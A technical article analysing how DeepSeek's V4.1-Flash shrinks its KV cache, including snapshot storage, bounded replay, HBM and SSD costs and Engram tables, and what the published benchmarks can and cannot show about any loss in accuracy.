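### Days for global KV, minutes for SWA KV

DeepSeek kept the snapshots far longer than anyone needed them. Global KV can be useful for days, for example when one employee asks about a company manual on Monday and another on Wednesday. But a snapshot helps only a request that resumes at exactly its position. Once the next turn begins, the conversation has newer snapshots, and nobody is likely to need the old ones again. DeepSeek found that its users' requests reused SWA KV only within minutes, during an active session.

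Agents leave many of these dead snapshots behind. In AgentX, a public benchmark built from records of real coding agents, the median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 input tokens but only 444 output tokens (vLLM, 2026). With two snapshots per turn, a 43-turn session on V4-Flash would leave 86 snapshots, or 276 MB, and the next turn would need just one of them.

For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek therefore stores the two kinds of KV in different places. Global KV stays in the persistent store for at least 72 hours. SWA KV goes into a shared pool of host memory, to which each machine contributes 10% of its memory, and expires after a few minutes. If a user returns after it expires, the service rebuilds the SWA KV.

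The pool can be small because its contents change quickly. An entry kept for five minutes occupies space for 1/864 as long as one kept for 72 hours. Snapshots have also become smaller because DeepSeek saves only the windows of the 20 encoder layers, which take about 1.5 MB. On a server with 2 TB of host memory, a tenth of that memory would hold more than 130,000 snapshots. DeepSeek doesn't publish the exact lifetime of entries or the size of its servers' memory, but it reports that the pool covers the vast majority of active sessions.

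vLLM handles the same problem in a different way for other models. It also keeps snapshots at the ends of prompts, but these don't help when two requests share only a page of instructions and then diverge. When vLLM meets such a shared beginning for the second time, it recomputes the missing state and saves a snapshot at that point for later requests. This suits text that many users share, but every snapshot still takes up storage.

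### One half times one quarter

Let *G* be the amount of global KV in V4's persistent store. SWA KV took up nearly as much again, so the whole store held about 2*G*. V4.1-Flash stores a quarter of *G* and no SWA KV:

$$\frac{G/4}{G + G} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{8}$$

The quarter is a property of the model, but the half depends on how people use it. Each turn of a V4 conversation added two snapshots, however little text it contained, so SWA KV took up a larger share when turns were short. The table estimates how much each turn adds to the store, using the byte counts from the previous sections:

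| New tokens per turn | V4-Flash, global KV | V4-Flash, SWA KV | V4.1-Flash, global KV | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.7 MB | 6.4 MB | 0.18 MB | 40 times |
| 2,000 | 7.0 MB | 6.4 MB | 1.8 MB | 7.6 times |
| 20,000 | 70.3 MB | 6.4 MB | 17.8 MB | 4.3 times |

At 2,000 tokens per turn, SWA KV makes up 48% of V4-Flash's total, which is consistent with DeepSeek's "nearly half". A service for short chats would reduce its SSD storage by far more than seven-eighths, while one that mostly receives long documents would reduce it by little more than three-quarters. DeepSeek's one-eighth figure is for its own mix of traffic, with the same workload for both models.

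The one-eighth figure also excludes the host memory pool, which now holds some of the SWA KV previously stored on SSDs. Host memory costs more per gigabyte than SSD storage, but the service needs much less of it.

To reach one-eighth, DeepSeek had to stop writing encoder snapshots to disk as well as shrink global KV. If it had kept writing two snapshots per turn, a 2,000-token turn would take up 4.8 MB instead of 1.8 MB, and SWA KV would account for 63% of it. Removing the snapshots matters more as global KV gets smaller.

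### Why exact rebuilding takes thousands of tokens

A window covers 128 tokens, so it might seem that running those 128 tokens through the model again would restore it. But the entries in a high layer also depend on earlier text. The top layer computes a token's entry from the token's vector, which the layer below has just updated by attending to the 127 tokens before it. The vectors of those tokens depend in turn on tokens further back, and so on down the stack. Each layer extends the reach by another 127 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the general limit for *L* layers and a window of *W* tokens:

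$$\text{maximum reach} = L\,(W - 1)$$

For V4.1-Flash, this is 40 × 127 = 5,080 tokens, which DeepSeek rounds up to *L* × 128, or 5,120. Global attention doesn't add to the distance, because the service can read the global KV for the earlier text from the store.

SWA Bounded Replay reruns only the last 128 tokens and ignores all window entries from before them. If the replay starts at position *s*, a token at position *i* attends to the window entries in this range:

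$$[\max(s,\; i - W + 1),\; i]$$

Without *s*, this would be the normal window. If the cached text is 95,700 tokens long, the replay starts at token 95,573, which attends only to itself. Token 95,600 attends to 28 tokens, and token 95,700 attends to the full 128.

In the first layer, all the rebuilt entries are correct, because they depend only on the tokens themselves. But token 95,573 leaves that layer without the information from its 127 predecessors, so its second-layer entry is slightly wrong. Token 95,700 had a full window, so its second-layer entry is still correct. In the second layer, though, it attends to neighbours whose entries are wrong, which affects its third-layer entry. From the third layer on, all the rebuilt entries are approximations.

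Only the sliding window is truncated, so a replayed token can still get information from the text before *s* through global attention if the indexer selects the right entries. Those entries come from the original, complete run.

### Encoder replay and decoder replay

DeepSeek uses this method in both halves of the model, but at different times and with different consequences.

Encoder replay happens only when the store has a request's global KV but not its SWA KV. The service runs the last 128 tokens of the cached text through the encoder together with the new text. It rebuilds only the SWA KV for the 128 cached tokens, leaves the stored global KV unchanged, and creates both kinds of KV for the new text.

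The new tokens attend to approximate windows, so their global KV also differs a little from what a full run would have produced. The service then saves this global KV, and later requests may reuse it for days. The saved values depend on where the cache hit ended. If two users send the same document, but one has the first 60,000 tokens in the cache and the other has 90,000, the replay will start in a different place for each, and the entries after those points won't be identical.

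Decoder replay happens at every prefill, with or without a cache hit, because DeepSeek never saves the decoder's windows. Exact replay would have to run the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 prompt tokens through the decoder. When an agent sends a 300-token tool result at the end of a long cached conversation, this replay would be most of the work. Bounded replay runs only the last 128 tokens through the decoder, which lets the Causal Encoder-Decoder design nearly halve prefill.

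Replay errors can't get into the persistent store, because the decoder's global KV comes from the encoder's output and the service uses the replayed decoder windows only to write the current answer. The replayed entries drop out of the window after 128 generated tokens, although the tokens generated in the meantime have attended to them.

DeepSeek also simulated decoder replay during post-training, so that the model could adapt to it. The company doesn't mention similar training for encoder replay.

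### A request after lunch

Suppose a user returns to a long conversation after an hour. Its first 95,700 tokens are in the cache, and the new message, with an attached file, adds 2,800. The snapshot in the memory pool has expired. The service proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the global KV for the 95,700 tokens and loads it from SSD, about 85 MB.
2. It runs tokens 95,573 to 95,700 and the 2,800 new tokens through the 20 encoder layers. The old tokens fill the windows, and the new ones also create global KV for the encoder.
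3. It projects the encoder's output for the new tokens into global KV for the decoder.
4. It runs the last 128 tokens of the prompt through the 20 decoder layers, which gives the first token of the answer.
5. It saves the new global KV to SSD and a new encoder snapshot to the memory pool. If the user replies within a few minutes, step 2 won't need the old tokens.

The table below shows the estimated computation in the same units as before, one per token per layer. The exact version has to run 2,560 tokens through the decoder and start the encoder another 2,560 tokens before the first token whose output the rest of the calculation uses.

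| Situation | 300 new tokens | 2,800 new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder windows in the memory pool | 8,560 | 58,560 |
| Encoder windows missing, bounded replay | 11,120 | 61,120 |
| Encoder windows missing, exact rebuilding | 153,600 | 158,400 |

For this user, a missing snapshot adds about 4% to the work. For an agent with only 300 new tokens, it adds 30%, but exact rebuilding would take almost 14 times as much work as bounded replay. Because bounded replay can make up for a missing snapshot with this little work, DeepSeek can let snapshots expire after minutes.

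### How far does window attention really reach?

Bounded replay will do little harm if a window entry contains hardly any information from far outside the window. Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect this. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) points out that a model has to pass information from distant text through several attention steps, which is hard to learn. *CItruS* (2024) adds that if particular layers handle particular kinds of information, some of it could be lost after only a few window lengths.

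DeepSeek cites an experiment by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PowerAttention*. They gave Qwen2-7B a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens and trained it to find a password in a long text. Information could in theory have travelled more than 50,000 tokens through the model's 28 layers, but the model did well up to 12,000 tokens and much worse at 16,000. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it couldn't retrieve passwords from the first half. Chen and colleagues estimate that the information had faded to almost nothing after six layers.

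This supports DeepSeek's claim that the real reach is much shorter than the theoretical one. It doesn't show that one window is enough, because six steps of 128 tokens would be 768 tokens, six times as many as DeepSeek replays. The distance also depends on training. Chen and colleagues tested their own attention pattern, in which tokens also attend to certain more distant positions, and trained simple classifiers to identify the password from the model's internal vectors. The classifier for the last token was right 56% of the time before the model had trained with this pattern, and every time afterwards.

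DeLise and Cromelin found that a window's cache entries can hold information from text before the window. They put a secret code in a prompt, followed it with filler text, and let five models keep cache entries for only the last 512 tokens. In one version, a model processed the whole prompt in order and dropped old entries as it went. In the other, it processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch, much as bounded replay does with 128. The models then picked the code from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

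Just after the code's own entry had left the cache, the models that had processed the whole prompt still got these scores:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

Models that had started from scratch could only guess once the code was outside their text. Later tokens must therefore have carried information about the code in their own entries, and recomputing the window destroyed it. The effect was strongest in Mistral and Muse Glimmer, which, like V4.1-Flash, were originally designed with sliding windows. In a second test with a longer introduction to the code, these two still scored 89% and 96% when the code was about ten tokens outside the window.

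But DeLise and Cromelin also cut the cache of Muse Glimmer's global layers to 512 tokens. V4.1-Flash keeps global KV for the whole context, so it could still look up the code there. Bounded replay is more likely to lose less distinct information. For example, a window entry might have carried information from a heading 300 tokens earlier, showing that a paragraph belongs to a list of rejected proposals. The indexer could find the heading again, but only if the heading scores high enough to be among the 512 selected entries. None of these experiments tested a model that combines 128-token windows with global KV in this way, so they don't show how much V4.1-Flash loses.

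### What DeepSeek and others report

DeepSeek reports that encoder replay "barely compromises response quality" and that decoder replay has a negligible effect, but it has published no scores for either claim. It also lists approximate rebuilding as a possible cause of errors in cases it hasn't tested, and plans more stress tests at the points where cached text ends and new text begins.

LMSYS ran one direct comparison in SGLang, using problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. V4.1-Flash gave 453 correct answers out of 480 both with and without replay. This is reassuring about decoder replay, but it is not a demanding test because competition problems are short. With a 200-token prompt, replay leaves out only 72 tokens. It is also weak evidence about encoder replay, which matters when someone resumes a long cached conversation.

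Developers of serving software treat the two forms differently. At launch, LMSYS described both as options that operators had to switch on. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1*, the program's deployment page for the model, now lists decoder replay as on by default for supported Nvidia and AMD setups and warns that it is "not numerically equivalent to full prefill". SGLang recommends switching it off for reinforcement learning if the probabilities have to match those in the training software exactly. vLLM's guide also lists decoder replay as on by default for AMD chips. Earlier AMD builds lacked the limit that keeps the window inside the replayed segment, and they crashed at the first cache hit.

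Decoder replay saves computing time, but storage falls to one-eighth only with encoder replay. At launch, SGLang could not combine encoder replay with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Operators who leave encoder replay off must either keep snapshots for any conversation that users may resume or recompute thousands of tokens.

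## How much less hardware does a whole service need?

A service that moves from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much SSD space for its caches, but it still needs far more than a quarter as many AI chips. This is because the chips' HBM also has to hold the weights, which have roughly tripled in size. An operator with few users needs more HBM than before. The savings on caches offset the larger weights only if a service keeps tens of millions of tokens in HBM at once.

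### What fills the HBM

HBM holds the weights, the global KV, the sliding windows and working space for intermediate results. The working space grows with the number of tokens the chip processes in one step.

vLLM gives figures for one copy of V4.1-Flash on four H200 chips. Each chip holds 87 GB of weights and has 41 GB for caches, which leaves about 13 GB of its 141 GB for everything else. The weights would take up more, but vLLM keeps the Engram lookup tables in host memory on this server.

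The official version of V4-Flash takes up about 167 GB on disk, according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide to the older model. Spread over the same four chips, that is 42 GB each. If both models need the same working space, the budgets compare like this:

| Per H200 chip | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42 GB | 87 GB |
| Working space and reserve | 13 GB | 13 GB |
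| Left for caches | 86 GB | 41 GB |
| Tokens of global KV that fit | 25 million | 46 million |

The sliding windows also take up cache space, but only about 3 MB per request. They would need 1.4 GB for 460 requests of 100,000 tokens each.

So with a cache a quarter of the size, the same chips hold nearly twice as many tokens, not four times as many. Even this assumes DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token. vLLM stores the cache less compactly and reports room for about 20 million tokens, which is fewer than the estimate for V4-Flash. (V4-Flash would probably also need more than its theoretical minimum in vLLM, so the real comparison may be closer.)

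### How many tokens pay for the larger weights?

The break-even point is the number of tokens at which the smaller cache has saved as much HBM as the larger weights cost. V4.1-Flash takes up 511 GB, of which the Engram tables and their scales account for 203 GB. With Engram in host memory:

$$N = \frac{\text{extra bytes of weights}}{\text{cache bytes saved per token}} = \frac{(511 - 203 - 167) \times 10^9}{3{,}514 - 890} \approx 54 \text{ million tokens}$$

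The result depends on where the operator keeps Engram and on how compactly the software stores the cache. Leng and colleagues report 1.6 KB of global KV per token in SGLang, almost twice DeepSeek's figure. Their figure matches the 1,630 bytes the cache would take up if SGLang stored the main entries in V4's eight-bit format.

| Setup | Extra weights in HBM | Saved per token | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
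| Engram in host memory, 890 bytes per token | 141 GB | 2,624 bytes | 54 million tokens |
| Engram in host memory, 1,630 bytes per token | 141 GB | 1,884 bytes | 75 million tokens |
| Engram in HBM, 890 bytes per token | 344 GB | 2,624 bytes | 131 million tokens |

These tokens are all in HBM at the same time, for each copy of the model. If a company has 20 programming agents waiting for an answer, each with a context of 142,000 tokens, that is 2.8 million tokens. The smaller cache then saves 7 GB, but the larger weights take up an extra 141 GB. To reach 54 million tokens, a service would need about 550 simultaneous requests of the average length in DeepSeek's Ascend traffic, or 27,000 short chats of 2,000 tokens each.

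Large services reach the break-even point. vLLM lists a setup in which eight Nvidia B300 chips share one copy of the model for decode and handle up to 1,344 requests at once. At 142,000 tokens each, these requests would need 191 million tokens of cache, three and a half times the break-even amount.

The formula assumes that the service stores each cache once. vLLM's figures for the four H200 chips only make sense if every chip keeps a copy of the whole cache. The saving is then four times as large, so the break-even on that server falls to about 17 million tokens.

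None of this applies to an operator who replaces V4-Pro, the larger V4 model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the new model's backbone has a third as many parameters as V4-Pro and its cache is much smaller, so the operator saves HBM from the first token.

### Engram, the part that can leave the chip

Engram is a set of tables that store learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. The model uses it in its second and fifteenth layers. At each token, the model takes the sequences formed by the last two, three and four tokens, such as "New York", "to New York" and "moved to New York". A fixed formula called a hash turns each sequence into row numbers. The model fetches those rows, and a learned gate determines how much of their content to add to the token's vector. The model can therefore look up some facts about common phrases without computing them in its layers.

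There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. Each length therefore has eight tables with slightly different numbers of rows, and two sequences that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. The sizes account for all of Engram's parameters:

$$2 \text{ places} \times 3 \text{ lengths} \times 8 \text{ tables} \times 16 \text{ million rows} \times 256 \text{ numbers} \approx 197 \text{ billion}$$

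Each token needs only one 256-byte row from each of the 48 tables, or about 12 KB out of 197 GB. One Ascend chip at full prefill load processes 26,030 new tokens per second, so the service has to fetch about 320 MB per second, which an ordinary connection between host and chip can easily carry.

The service can also work out which Engram rows it needs before the first layer starts, because the row numbers depend only on the text. A router, by contrast, can't choose a token's experts until the token's vector reaches the experts' layer. DeepSeek requests the rows in the background, and those for the second layer arrive while the chip computes the first.

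Keeping Engram's tables in host memory takes 203 GB. DeepSeek can divide them among machines that read each other's memory over the network, but an operator with one server needs room for all 203 GB on that server. Sometimes it is better to keep the tables in the chips' own memory (HBM). DeepSeek does this during reinforcement learning because host memory had become so fragmented that programs ran out of it. vLLM also does it on the decode machines of its largest GB300 setups, where up to 32 chips share one copy.

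### What does a smaller cache do for throughput?

More room for caches helps only if memory limits the service. Leng and colleagues tested this on four GB200 chips with their altered V4.1-Flash, which passes each token through 18 encoder layers eight times. They compared a cache that kept separate entries for each pass with one that kept only the last pass's entries. They simulated the larger cache by limiting the available space, so both versions did the same computation.

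| Test | 8.5 KB per token | 1.6 KB per token | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, prompts of 8,000 tokens | 142.5 | 185.1 | 1.3 times |
| Tokens per second per chip, decode at 32,000 tokens | 289.3 | 818.5 | 2.8 times |
| Simultaneous requests of 128,000 tokens | 7 | 38 | 5.4 times |
| Median wait for the first token, 512 concurrent agent requests | 345.1 s | 11.6 s | 29.7 times |

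Here a cache about one-fifth the size raised throughput only 1.3 times for fairly short prompts, but much more for long ones. The very large difference in the last row arose because the larger caches no longer fit in memory, so the server discarded conversations still in use and had to compute them again at the next turn. The repeated layers add computation for every token, so the ratios for the ordinary model may well differ. But a smaller cache should still help little while memory has room to spare, and a lot once a larger cache would overflow it.

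### The saving on SSDs

Half a terabyte of weights is small next to the stored caches, so the weights don't offset the saving on SSDs. At full load, one of DeepSeek's Ascend chips handles 26,030 new prompt tokens per second, according to 凤凰网. Each token takes 890 bytes, so the service writes 23 MB per second for that chip, or 2 TB a day. Keeping everything for 72 hours takes 6 TB of SSD space for each such chip. V4-Flash, with eight times the footprint, would need 48 TB.

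V4.1-Flash also reads less data from storage. With 97.2% of the input coming from stored caches, the same chip takes in about 904,000 cached tokens per second. Loading all of them from the persistent store would require 0.8 GB per second with V4.1-Flash, compared with 3.2 GB per second with V4-Flash.

Storing caches for days causes little wear on the drives, because a drive that keeps each cache for 72 hours overwrites its full capacity only once every three days. In *华为已为KV Cache单独做存储，专用SSD规格却还没定下来*, an October 2026 article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, a pseudonymous storage executive describes a KV cache product that first called for drives able to survive three full overwrites a day, and later nine. Those rates would fit caches kept for about three to eight hours.

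### Separate machines, drafting and memory traffic

DeepSeek runs prefill, decode and image encoding on separate groups of machines. The smaller cache speeds up the handover from prefill to decode. For the average Ascend request, the global KV is 88 MB instead of 346 MB. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, the transfer takes about 2 milliseconds instead of 7.

But each group of machines needs its own copy of the weights. In the vLLM setup with eight B300 chips for decode, another ten chips do prefill in pairs, and each pair has a full copy of the model, so the whole service holds six copies. Their extra weights total 846 GB, which raises the break-even to 322 million tokens. The 191 million tokens on the decode chips are no longer enough to reach it.

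The faster prefill makes up for some of this. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each prompt token, and V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion. If arithmetic is the limit, V4-Flash would need about eight pairs of prefill chips to handle the load that V4.1-Flash handles with five pairs, a difference of six chips. In a service like this, skipping half the layers during prefill may save more hardware than the smaller cache does.

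Two other changes raise throughput without shrinking the cache. DSpark is the model's system for speculative decoding. Its small network drafts five tokens in one pass, and the large model can check all five in a single step, fetching its weights only once. Suppose each draft token has a 78% chance of being right if the ones before it were right. The expected number of tokens from one step, including the one that the large model always adds itself, is:

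$$1 + 0.78 + 0.78^2 + 0.78^3 + 0.78^4 + 0.78^5 \approx 3.5$$

vLLM's benchmarks assume almost exactly this average, 3.51. The fifth draft token survives only 29% of the time, though, and checking it takes computation that another user's request could have used. DSpark therefore estimates how likely each token is to survive, and checks fewer of them when the machines are busy. In vLLM, this adjustment works on Nvidia's chips but not yet on AMD's, which always check all five. The drafting network adds about 14 billion parameters to the weights.

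Single-Pass *m*HC reduces the traffic between the processor and HBM. In V4 and V4.1, the model carries four parallel versions of each token's vector from one block of computation to the next and mixes them along the way. V4 first combined the vectors, then read them all again to calculate the mixing weights, and then a third time to apply the weights. V4.1-Flash applies the weights that the previous block has already calculated, so one reading is enough:

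$$\text{V4: } (4n + 4)\,d = 102{,}400 \qquad \text{V4.1: } (2n + 2)\,d = 51{,}200$$

These are the numbers read and written per token between two blocks, for *n* = 4 versions of a vector with *d* = 5,120 numbers. This makes each step faster but frees almost no memory, because the chip discards these vectors as it goes.

### Running it outside DeepSeek

For a small operator, V4.1-Flash is harder to run than its predecessor. vLLM reports that V4-Flash loads on a single AMD MI325X with 256 GB, although only with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. For V4.1-Flash, vLLM recommends 614 GB in total, which is the size of the weights plus a fifth. Moving Engram to host memory lowers the requirement:

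| Machine | AI chips | Weights in host memory | Room for caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 4 | Engram | about 20 million tokens |
| MI325X server | 4 | Engram | 11.18 million tokens |
| Nvidia DGX Station | 1 GB300 | Engram and 64 GB of experts | 3.09 million tokens |

Even with Engram in host memory, two MI300X chips were 13.5 GiB short of memory before vLLM could reserve any space for caches, so the program did not start.

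The DGX Station, a workstation for one desk, can hold all of V4-Flash in its HBM, but V4.1-Flash has to fetch some of its experts from slower memory. V4.1-Flash still generates 90.5 tokens per second for one user, and around 420 per second in total for 16 users, or about 26 each.

Helix (2026), a company that serves language models on its own machines, reported in the blog post *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* that it couldn't use the model at launch because the weights didn't fit on half of its server. The server has eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chips, which Helix divides into two groups of four so that one copy of a model can keep running while the other restarts. Each group has 382 GiB of memory, and the weights take up 475 GiB. One copy would have fitted on all eight chips, but then Helix would have lost the spare. Storing Engram in four bits would have saved only about 98 GB, not enough to leave room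 for anything besides the weights.

Helix was waiting for smaller weights or for somewhere else to store Engram. vLLM can now store Engram elsewhere on chips other than Helix's. Without Engram, the weights are about 286 GiB, which would fit into one of Helix's groups if the software supported Helix's chips. Making the cache four times smaller did not help with Helix's problem.

### DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips

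On 1 December, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, for anyone to use and change. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that Ascend 950 machines already handle a substantial amount of live traffic.

Over two hours of live service, half of all requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. These speeds are good for prompts that average 98,000 tokens, but they depend mostly on the stored caches. An average request has about 2,800 new tokens, which a fully loaded chip processes in roughly a tenth of a second. Without the caches, the chip would need almost four seconds to process the whole prompt. An operator whose users rarely repeat their text is unlikely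 to get similar results.

### MiniMax M4 keeps active caches on SSDs

DeepSeek keeps a request's global KV in HBM while the model writes the answer, and uses SSDs only between requests. The Chinese company MiniMax relies more on SSDs for M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model released in early December. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), MiniMax's MFlashKV system moves much of the cache to SSDs even during use, and keeps only frequently used data in the chip's own memory.

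SSDs are normally too slow for this, because a sparse attention layer uses its entries as soon as it chooses them, and the chip would have to wait for the drive in every such layer. M4 instead selects blocks of the cache two layers before it uses them, and the chip fetches them from a pool of SSDs while it continues computing, according to 第一财经's *MiniMax开源 MFlashKV* (2026). At 100 tokens per second, a model has 10 milliseconds for each token. If it had 60 layers, two of them would take about a third of a millisecond, and a fast SSD can start to deliver data in around a tenth of a millisecond.

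V4.1-Flash couldn't simply adopt this method. For the 30 layers that reuse a selection, the needed entries are known in advance, but the other eight select their own entries and read them immediately. The indexer keys would have to stay in fast memory regardless.

MiniMax reports that M4 generates text as fast with the cache on SSDs as with everything in the chip's memory, and that Chinese-made SSDs cut the cost by about 99.4%. That figure can only refer to the cost of storing the cache, because the weights still need fast memory. At four bits per parameter, M4's weights would take up about 1.4 TB, almost three times as much as V4.1-Flash's.

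The company also published a throughput of 1,589 tokens per second on each Ascend 950DT chip, enough to serve about 16 users at 100 tokens per second each. Downing (2026), in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4*, covered this for Tom's Hardware as a success for Huawei's chip. But the rival results on Nvidia's GB300 come from other models. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026) points out that MiniMax didn't run M4 on both chips, so the comparison can't separate the chip's effect from the model's.

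### Will the world need fewer memory chips?

If every AI company shrank its caches as much as DeepSeek did and nothing else changed, the same conversations would need less memory, and memory chip makers would have reason to worry. The usual reply is that companies will use the freed memory for longer contexts and more users. To cancel the savings, the number of tokens held in HBM would have to grow fourfold, and the number stored on SSDs eightfold.

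HBM demand seems the less likely of the two to fall. The weights take up most of the HBM in small deployments, and DeepSeek used part of the saving for a larger model. Operators also find other uses for free space. On AMD's MI325X, vLLM offers a faster way to run the layers that keeps extra copies of some weights, which raises the memory used for weights on each chip from 99 to 170 GiB. This would be a bad trade if the cache were large, but V4.1-Flash's cache is small enough that the server still has room for 11.18 million tokens.

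Each conversation takes an eighth of the SSD space, so more of them are worth keeping. A storage researcher in 雷峰网 gives the example of a service that raises its share of cached input from 90% to 95%, which halves the share it has to recompute, from 10% to 5%. But the last few percent come from old conversations that users rarely return to, so the service has to store a great many of them to gain a few more cache hits.

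The researcher also expects caches on SSDs to replace ordinary server memory more than HBM, because the cache normally has to return to HBM before the model can generate text. M4 is an exception because most of its cache stays on the drives. The storage executive in the same article estimates that ordinary memory costs tens of times as much as the same amount of SSD space, and that some designs replace one terabyte of memory with five or ten terabytes of SSDs. Such designs shift demand from one kind of memory chip to another.

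The executive says orders have been rising so far. Some North American customers have already bought more SSDs for KV caches, while most such projects in China are still being planned. The executive sells storage and so has an interest in reporting higher demand, but the account does describe actual purchases.

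## What do the savings cost in accuracy?

DeepSeek has not published a measurement of how the memory and storage savings affect accuracy. V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Flash on most benchmarks, so the smaller cache clearly didn't ruin the model. But V4.1-Flash is also larger, and DeepSeek trained it on different data, and either change could hide a loss from compression. Tom's Hardware linked the model's low running costs to its tendency to make up facts, but that tendency probably has little to do with the cache.

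### The base models

A base model is the product of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares three base models on 16 text benchmarks, all run in DeepSeek's own test framework with the same settings. Six of the results are:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-V2 | questions about long texts | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |
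| SimpleQA-Verified | short factual questions | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics in English | 90.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| MGSM | school mathematics in several languages | 85.7 | 84.4 | 80.2 |

Across all 16 benchmarks, V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash on 11, loses on four and ties on one, with an average gain of 2.7 points. DeepSeek's description of it as "fully on par" with its predecessors is generous in the case of V4-Pro, which scores higher on 12 of the 16 and leads by almost 13 points on SimpleQA-Verified.

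LongBench-V2 matters most here because it is the only one of the 16 benchmarks that DeepSeek lists as a long-context test. V4.1-Flash scored just half a point higher than V4-Flash on it. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters, and V4-Pro's score suggests that larger models do better on this test, so a larger gain might have been expected. A loss from compression would explain the shortfall, but so would chance. If DeepSeek used all 503 questions in LongBench-V2, half a point is two or three questions, and random variation alone can easily shift the difference between two models by three points.

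The drop of 5.5 points on MGSM is harder to dismiss. Could the cache be responsible? The prompts are short, but selection begins to leave text out surprisingly early. V4.1-Flash's decoder layers attend to at most 640 tokens, so they start skipping text once the context is longer than that. In V4-Flash's CSA layers, the selected entries alone covered about 2,000 tokens. If this were the cause, though, GSM8K should have suffered too, because DeepSeek tested both with eight worked examples in the prompt. GSM8K rose by 2.2 points. (The argument isn't watertight, since the same problem can take more tokens in other languages.)

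The training data is a more likely cause. DeepSeek filtered low-quality machine-translated text out of the new corpus, which may have left the model with less training text in some languages. However, its score rose by 2.9 points on MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages.

These results also cover only part of the compression, because the base model didn't yet have the four-bit main KV or the decoder's shortlist. The comparison tests at most the shared caches and the encoder-decoder split.

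DeepSeek also measured how well the three base models predict its internal documents, private code and academic material, and V4.1-Flash did best on every set. This score is an average over all the text, and most words are predictable from the sentences just before them, so a model could lose the ability to find one distant detail and still score almost the same. For example, the smaller encoder-decoder models that Leng and colleagues trained predicted text well on average but were weaker at exact recall.

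### The finished models

After post-training, the gains over V4-Flash are much larger, especially for agents. DeepSWE tests agents on software projects, and Terminal-Bench gives them tasks to complete in a command-line terminal. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions. DeepSeek's figures, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for comparison, are:

| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
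|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 51.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 | 93.4 |

V4.1-Flash roughly quadrupled V4-Flash's scores on the two newer versions of Terminal-Bench. Agents build up long histories of commands and results, so a model that regularly lost track of its context would be unlikely to improve this much. DeepSeek also found that results on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, kept improving as it raised the maximum context in reinforcement learning to a million tokens, so the model evidently makes some use of such long contexts.

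But high agent scores are weaker evidence of good recall than they seem, because agents can look up what they have forgotten. An agent that has lost a line from a configuration file can open the file again, which takes one extra step. When someone asks a single question about a long contract, the model answers without rereading the contract.

The score also depends on the test setup. DeepSeek ran the same model in eight configurations of agent software, and its DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5 to 74.2. The table gives the highest score, which came from the program that the benchmark officially requires. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from 100 to 25 on DeepSeek's scale lowered the score by about eight points. A loss of a point or two from compression would be hard to spot among differences this large, and the 0.2-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is too small to be meaningful.

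DeepSeek's evaluation of the finished model doesn't include a dedicated long-context benchmark.

### Why the scores can't isolate the effect of compression

The difference between two models' scores is the sum of everything that changed between them. If the effects simply add up:

$$\Delta_{\text{score}} = \Delta_{\text{size}} + \Delta_{\text{training}} + \Delta_{\text{compression}}$$

Only the net change in score is known. The half-point gain on LongBench-V2 could mean that size and training added half a point and compression had no effect, or that size and training added four points and compression lowered the score by three and a half.

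Several changes belong in the other two terms. The backbone nearly doubled in size, and DeepSeek added Engram. It trained the model on 45 trillion tokens of a new corpus that included images, and it changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. It also built large new collections of practice tasks for agents. DeepSeek credits better data and practice environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training.

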